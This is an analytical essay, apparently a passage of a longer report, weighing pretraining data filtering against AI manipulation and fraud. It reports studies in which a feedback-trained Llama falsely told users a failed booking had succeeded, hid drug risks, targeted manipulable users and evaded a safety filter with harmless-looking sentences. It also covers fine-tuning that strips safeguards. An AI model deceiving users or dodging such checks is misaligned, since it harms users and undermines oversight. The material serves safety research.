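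A developer can miss fewer demonstrations by accepting the loss of more descriptions. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier could filter medical text effectively if they set it to flag more tokens and trained the model with enough computation. In the invented corpus, a stricter setting might catch 99% of demonstrations and wrongly remove 15% of descriptions, leaving 2,500 demonstrations and losing 90,000 descriptions. The model might still learn to recognize manipulation well, because 510,000 descriptions would remain and many repeat the same advice. But the filter would tend to remove the descriptions that explain manipulation most concretely, since these look most like demonstrations.

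### Deleting, masking, rewriting or tagging

Deleting documents that mix description with demonstration is the simplest treatment, since nobody has to judge where a quotation ends. It suits documents that consist mostly of quoted manipulation with a line of comment. But deleting a court judgment or a detailed fraud warning removes the text most likely to teach a model to recognise manipulation.

Rathi and Radford's *loss masking* would keep the quotation in the document without training the model to produce it. Finding the words to mask is easy in the FBI's warning, which sets the scam text apart, but difficult in a victim's account that switches between quotation and paraphrase. Even when the masking is accurate, the model may still learn from the masked text, as happened with de la Fuente and Conmy's boxed answers.

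With *recontextualisation*, a language model replaces the quotation with an explanation. Maini and colleagues told the rewriting model to make each sentence safe when read in isolation, which would exclude quoting a scam message verbatim. Rewriting removes more of the scammer's wording than masking does, but the model being trained loses practice at diagnosing a real message. The rewritten text may also explain the tactic better than the original, which could help a model perform it.

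Tagging leaves everything in the corpus and labels the harmful parts. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version called conditional training. A separate model scores the text for how acceptable people would find it, and the language model learns to predict text given its score. The developer can then ask the trained model for acceptable text. Conditional training reduced undesirable output by up to a factor of ten, even when prompts were designed to provoke it, and the models did as well on other tasks as conventionally trained ones.

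*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a later account of Korbak and colleagues' experiments, reports that their method, conditional training, beat four alternatives, including filtering, on nearly every measure, although filtering did better on a programming test. It also mentions follow-up work that got good results on toxicity after tagging only a fraction of the data. Korbak and colleagues' models were small, at around 100 million parameters.

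A tag can also record a document's source, which doesn't require a classifier that understands the text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a model trained with information about each document's source. When given Wikipedia's address and left to write freely, the model produced significantly less toxic text than a conventional model. Source tags could similarly mark consumer protection sites and collections of scam messages, but they would help little with a document that contains both descriptions and demonstrations.

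Maini and colleagues instead inserted the tag at random points in unsafe text, at 5% of the positions, and never in safe text. Because the model has to predict where the tag will appear, it practices judging whether what it has just read is harmful. When the finished model writes, a search procedure considers several continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag.

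The timing of the tags seemed to matter. After the mathematics fine-tuning described earlier, the model that had seen tags in pretraining complied with about 8% of harmful requests, compared with about 30% for a conventionally pretrained model that saw them only in post-training. Timing may not explain the whole difference, because conventional pretraining also lacked the rewritten text and refusals.

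Tagging looks like the best of these treatments for helping a model recognize manipulation, and a promising one for making it less inclined to manipulate, but it leaves the model's skill at manipulation intact. Anyone who can download the model could use the unacceptable tag to make it produce harmful text. A company that runs its model on its own servers can prevent this by controlling the tags itself.

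### Removing the examples that seem responsible

Accurate sorting helps only if the unwanted behaviour comes from the text the filter removes. Researchers tested this assumption in 2026 with OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, using post-training data rather than a pretraining corpus. They fine-tuned the model on about 25,000 examples and chose several habits it showed afterwards, such as telling upset users that their feelings are valid, presenting both sides of an argument, and refusing harmful requests.

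For each habit, they ranked the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to it, removed the top 10% or 25%, and fine-tuned the original model again. They tried four ranking methods, including one that used scores from a language model that read every example. Removing the highest-ranked examples generally worked no better than removing the same number at random, with refusal the main exception.

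Training only on coding problems also produced many of the habits. The researchers' best guess is that OLMo 3 had already learned them before this fine-tuning, which did little to cause them and mostly made the model behave like an assistant. Earlier training had included material much like the fine-tuning examples. The explanation is tentative because the experiment was a quick, simplified version of real post-training.

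The same methods did much better in a control experiment with a known source of bad behaviour. The researchers mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on such advice can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then tried different ways of choosing 6,000 examples to remove.

| How they chose what to remove | Reckless examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
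|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Estimated influence on the model's behaviour | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Changes in the model's activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

The language model found nearly all the reckless advice, and the misalignment disappeared even though 163 bad examples remained. Scam messages may be as easy to identify as reckless financial advice, which is encouraging for the filter. But misalignment didn't depend only on how many bad examples remained. The activation-based method removed slightly fewer than the influence-based method, yet it produced a model that gave half as many misaligned answers.

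The control measured propensity rather than ability, since the model could presumably have written bad financial advice without this training. It therefore doesn't show that removing scam messages would leave a model unable to write them. The failure with ordinary habits doesn't directly apply to a pretraining filter either, because the filter acts before the model has learned anything. But it is a reason for concern about the parts of manipulation that look harmless on their own, such as flattery, reassurance and a well-timed request, because they appear in too many ordinary documents for any filter to remove.

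## Other ways a model acquires the skill

Even if a developer solved these sorting problems and removed every demonstration of manipulation from the pretraining corpus, the model could still learn the skill from ordinary persuasive text, from post-training, or from material that users supply later. Most of the evidence on these routes concerns political persuasion or biology. One set of experiments did produce manipulative models, but the people they manipulated were simulated.

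### What honest persuasion already teaches

A perfect filter would keep every newspaper column, charity appeal, debate and sales letter that persuades honestly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive leading models are when told to rely on information. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The table compares each group's effect with the effect of a chat about an unrelated topic.

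| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but this did not close the gap.

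The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human reply length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. People who said they relied on stories, shared values or careful listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

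A model can learn to write dense, relevant argument from encyclopedias and news reports. This isn't manipulation, but it becomes deception when the claims are false. False claims seemed to persuade participants about as well as true ones. Participants were also bad at noticing them, as their sense that a persuader had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. A model that has only learned to write believable arguments may therefore be able to give a fraudster a believable lie.

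One experiment came closer to fraud than the others because it involved money. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p. The AI was instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Someone running a fake charity could use much the same conversation and change only where the money goes.

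The experiment is weaker evidence about victims who are on their guard. The participants had signed up for a paid study, the charity was real, and the most they could lose was a pound they had just been given. A fraudster posing as a lover or a bank clerk would also have to write short messages at a human pace, constraints that removed the AI's lead over the coached debaters. But most frauds don't require anyone more persuasive than an elite debater.

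It is harder to judge how much fiction, negotiation and reasoning about other minds contribute, because these experiments did not isolate them. Records of haggling, for example, show how people hide what they would accept, a skill that probably matters more for a romance scam than for an argument about tax. The models in these experiments, like those in the recognition studies, had also read plenty of manipulation in pretraining.

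### Training a model to persuade

Post-training could add to whatever skill a model learns from the corpus. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, using experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. They again measured the change in agreement on a 100-point scale, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

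The researchers tried two methods on a small and a large version of Llama 3.1. The first was supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. The second used a *reward model*, a separate model that scores possible outputs, which they trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's view. At each turn, Llama generated at least 12 candidate replies and the reward model selected one.

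Fine-tuning on successful conversations raised persuasiveness by 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance. Choosing replies with the reward model raised it by 2.32 points. The small Llama's persuasiveness rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Choosing replies this way added much less to commercial models, about 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

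The reward model had learned from measured changes in people's views, so it could pick out replies that work, not just recognise manipulation. A developer or fraudster with similar records for scams could use them in the same way to select replies that succeed, even with no demonstrations in the pretraining corpus, as long as the model writing the replies sometimes produced a good one by itself.

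The fine-tuning result is harder to interpret. Adding thousands of conversations that demonstrated persuasion barely improved performance, so removing demonstrations might also have little effect. But the models had already been trained on a great deal of persuasive text and may have had nothing left to learn from these examples. A model trained without any such text might gain much more from them.

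Post-training can also change how persuasive a model is without anyone outside the company knowing why. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believed the two were the same size. Whatever OpenAI changed had a larger effect than the 3.2 points the researchers estimated would come from pretraining a model with 100 times as much computation as the largest current ones.

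These experiments measured political persuasion, much of it honest, but they are relevant to manipulation because greater persuasiveness usually came with less accuracy. The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, and the share was 12.5 points lower for the newer GPT-4o than for the older one. But the false claims may have been a by-product of making more claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the large Llama to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

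### Manipulation that earns approval

A developer can also accidentally teach a model to manipulate. Companies have an incentive to train chatbots on users' ratings, since the ratings are free and reflect what customers like. Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using Llama 3 8B, which had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. Over several rounds, the researchers used the ratings to train Llama to produce more of what users liked, without supplying any examples of manipulation.

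In one setting, Llama tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so Llama learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a drug, and rated the conversation higher if they went ahead and enjoyed it. Llama learned to leave out the risks, and many more of them went ahead. In a third, modelled on therapy, Llama learned to encourage users to do harmful things they already wanted to do.

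This is the most direct evidence that a model can come to manipulate without being shown how. Most of it concerns propensity, because Llama could presumably have written "Your flight is booked" before the training. The advice setting also measured something like performance, by counting how often users did what Llama steered them towards, but those users were language models, which may be easier to steer than people. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to convince human annotators that wrong answers were right.

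Llama also learned to target users it could manipulate. When only 2% of the simulated therapy users would reward harmful encouragement, it gave those users that encouragement and behaved properly with the rest. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity mostly did not detect the change.

Williams and colleagues then tried something close to filtering demonstrations. Another model read the conversations before each round of training and discarded those it judged harmful. This often reduced the harmful behaviour but did not reliably stop it. In the therapy and political settings, Llama learned to produce harmful replies consistently even though only borderline conversations remained in its training data. In the booking setting, the filter stopped Llama from lying about the result. It learned instead to talk users out of the trip with sentences that a filter would individually classify as harmless,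 such as doubts about the weather in New York.

A defender of the proposal can reply that all these models had ordinary pretraining, and that training on ratings can only reinforce behavior the model produces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unfiltered model lies about a failed booking in 1 reply out of 100, and a filtered model in 1 out of 10,000. If each round samples 1,000 replies, the unfiltered model produces about ten lies for users to reward, while the filtered model has about a 10% chance of producing any. But over ten rounds that chance rises to 63%, and once users reward a lie, the model becomes more likely to lie again.

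So a filter might delay this kind of learning considerably if it made the behaviour that rare. It almost certainly wouldn't make a false booking confirmation that rare, because honest companies send the same sentence every day. The delay would probably be longer for behaviour that takes several coordinated steps, such as building trust before asking for money, because a model is less likely to produce it by chance.

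### Examples and instructions in the prompt

Anyone using a filtered model can also supply the missing material in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this for biology with 1,000 multiple-choice questions designed to be hard for non-experts on their own but trivial with the abstract of a particular paper. Models whose pretraining data had been filtered to remove the subject did well when the prompt included the abstract.

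The researchers largely prevented this by adding *circuit breaking*, a kind of post-training that scrambles a model's activations when it processes text on a forbidden subject. But it failed when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. It would also suit manipulation badly, because a model that couldn't process a scam message properly could hardly explain to a worried user why it is a scam.

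The biology test was easy for the model because the passage contained the answer. Adapting a scam text is nearly as easy. A fraudster can paste in the toll message and ask for a version about parking fines, and the model only has to rewrite a short text. An old transcript of a romance scam helps less, because the next victim will say different things.

The best evidence on manipulation itself comes from Akbulut and colleagues, whose instructions made Gemini use manipulative tactics more often but did not make it better at changing people's views on policy. A prompt can evidently supply the tactics, but it is less clear whether it can supply the skill to use them well.

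*Deep Ignorance* notes that if a model can find dangerous information only by searching for it, the model adds little to the harm, because the user could have searched too. Similarly, a fraudster who has a scam script to paste in could already use it without the model. The model adds the ability to translate the script, adapt it to each target and answer thousands of people at once, all of which it can learn from harmless text.

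### How quickly a model could relearn

If anyone can download a model, an attacker can also fine-tune it on whatever the developer removed. *Deep Ignorance* reports its most encouraging result against this kind of attack. Its filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on potentially dangerous biology. The strict version deleted every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version had a classifier review some of the flagged documents and restore those that looked harmless. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining documents.

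The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best existing post-training methods. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking, didn't restore the filtered models' knowledge at all.

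The attack needed little computing, about 17 hours on two processors. The researchers think good data would be an attacker's main expense. Their attack used 24,453 documents from a project whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

*DETER* found that filtering was easier to undo for medicine. The researchers removed medical documents from the corpus, then measured how much fine-tuning a model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. A one-billion-parameter model needed only about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. The difference from *Deep Ignorance* is probably due largely to the tests. A model can get much better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, whereas answering an exam question requires a particular fact.

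To make relearning harder, *DETER* regularly interrupted pretraining to make the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many, though the paper acknowledges that this is still a small amount. The method also damaged the model's knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject it was meant to keep. Scam messages most closely resemble genuine bills and appeals, and the examples quoted in fraud warnings, so training a model against scams in this way might weaken its ability to recognise them.

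Neither experiment involved a conversational skill, which a model would probably relearn faster than biology. Learning one fact about viruses seldom teaches a model another. A filtered model could already write the separate parts of a scam text, so fine-tuning would mainly have to teach it to combine them. The data is also easy to get, because fraudsters send scam messages to millions of people and public agencies reprint them.

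*Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works less well against toxicity because it gives lasting protection against precise knowledge from a small share of the corpus, but not against propensities. In the paper's tests, filtered models trained by Maini and colleagues did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The ability to manipulate people is neither a propensity nor precise knowledge from a few documents.

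Long frauds may be an exception. Complete transcripts of successful ones are much scarcer than scam texts, and fine-tuning failed in the 2025 persuasion experiments, which suggests that copying good conversations may not be enough to make a model good at them. The method that worked needed a record of how people responded. At nine minutes each, the 56,283 conversations behind the reward model would have taken participants more than 8,000 hours. A researcher has to pay for that time, but a criminal group that already runs such frauds does not, and it may have years of transcripts on file. A newcomer would have neither the records nor a quick way to collect them.

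### What a higher cost is worth

The stated aim of *DETER* is to make relearning harder, and supporters of the proposal could justify a filter for manipulation the same way, without claiming that relearning is impossible. Many people who would ask a chatbot to write a scam would not collect a dataset, rent processors and fine-tune a model. A filter could stop some of them even if it barely slowed down an expert.

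The case for filtering is strongest for openly released models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for suspicious prompts, refuse to fine-tune on scam messages and close accounts. Once it releases a model for download, it can do none of this and can't recall the copies. Attackers usually need at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning to remove safeguards added in post-training. But they would at least have to teach the model whatever a filter had kept it from learning.

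But only one person has to pay to restore the skill. If that costs $1,000 and 1,000 fraudsters share the resulting model, it works out to a dollar each. Fraudsters can also keep using unfiltered models that are already available for download, so filtering a new model protects people only to the extent that it would otherwise be more useful for fraud than existing ones. For scam texts about unpaid tolls, which existing models write well enough, the difference must be close to zero. It could be substantial for conversations that last for weeks, where relearning is also likely to cost the most.

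Developers may try to make the skill even harder to restore by filtering more data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test on the subject fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's above-chance accuracy, with no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities. The researchers did not test how quickly fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

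Chen and colleagues suggest that a similar filter could make models less able and less inclined to deceive people. Their filter would remove text such as AI research papers that describe effective strategies for deception. Filtering by text type would keep these papers. Removing them would make it harder for a model to pick up the skill indirectly, but would also remove some of the explanations meant to help it recognise manipulation.
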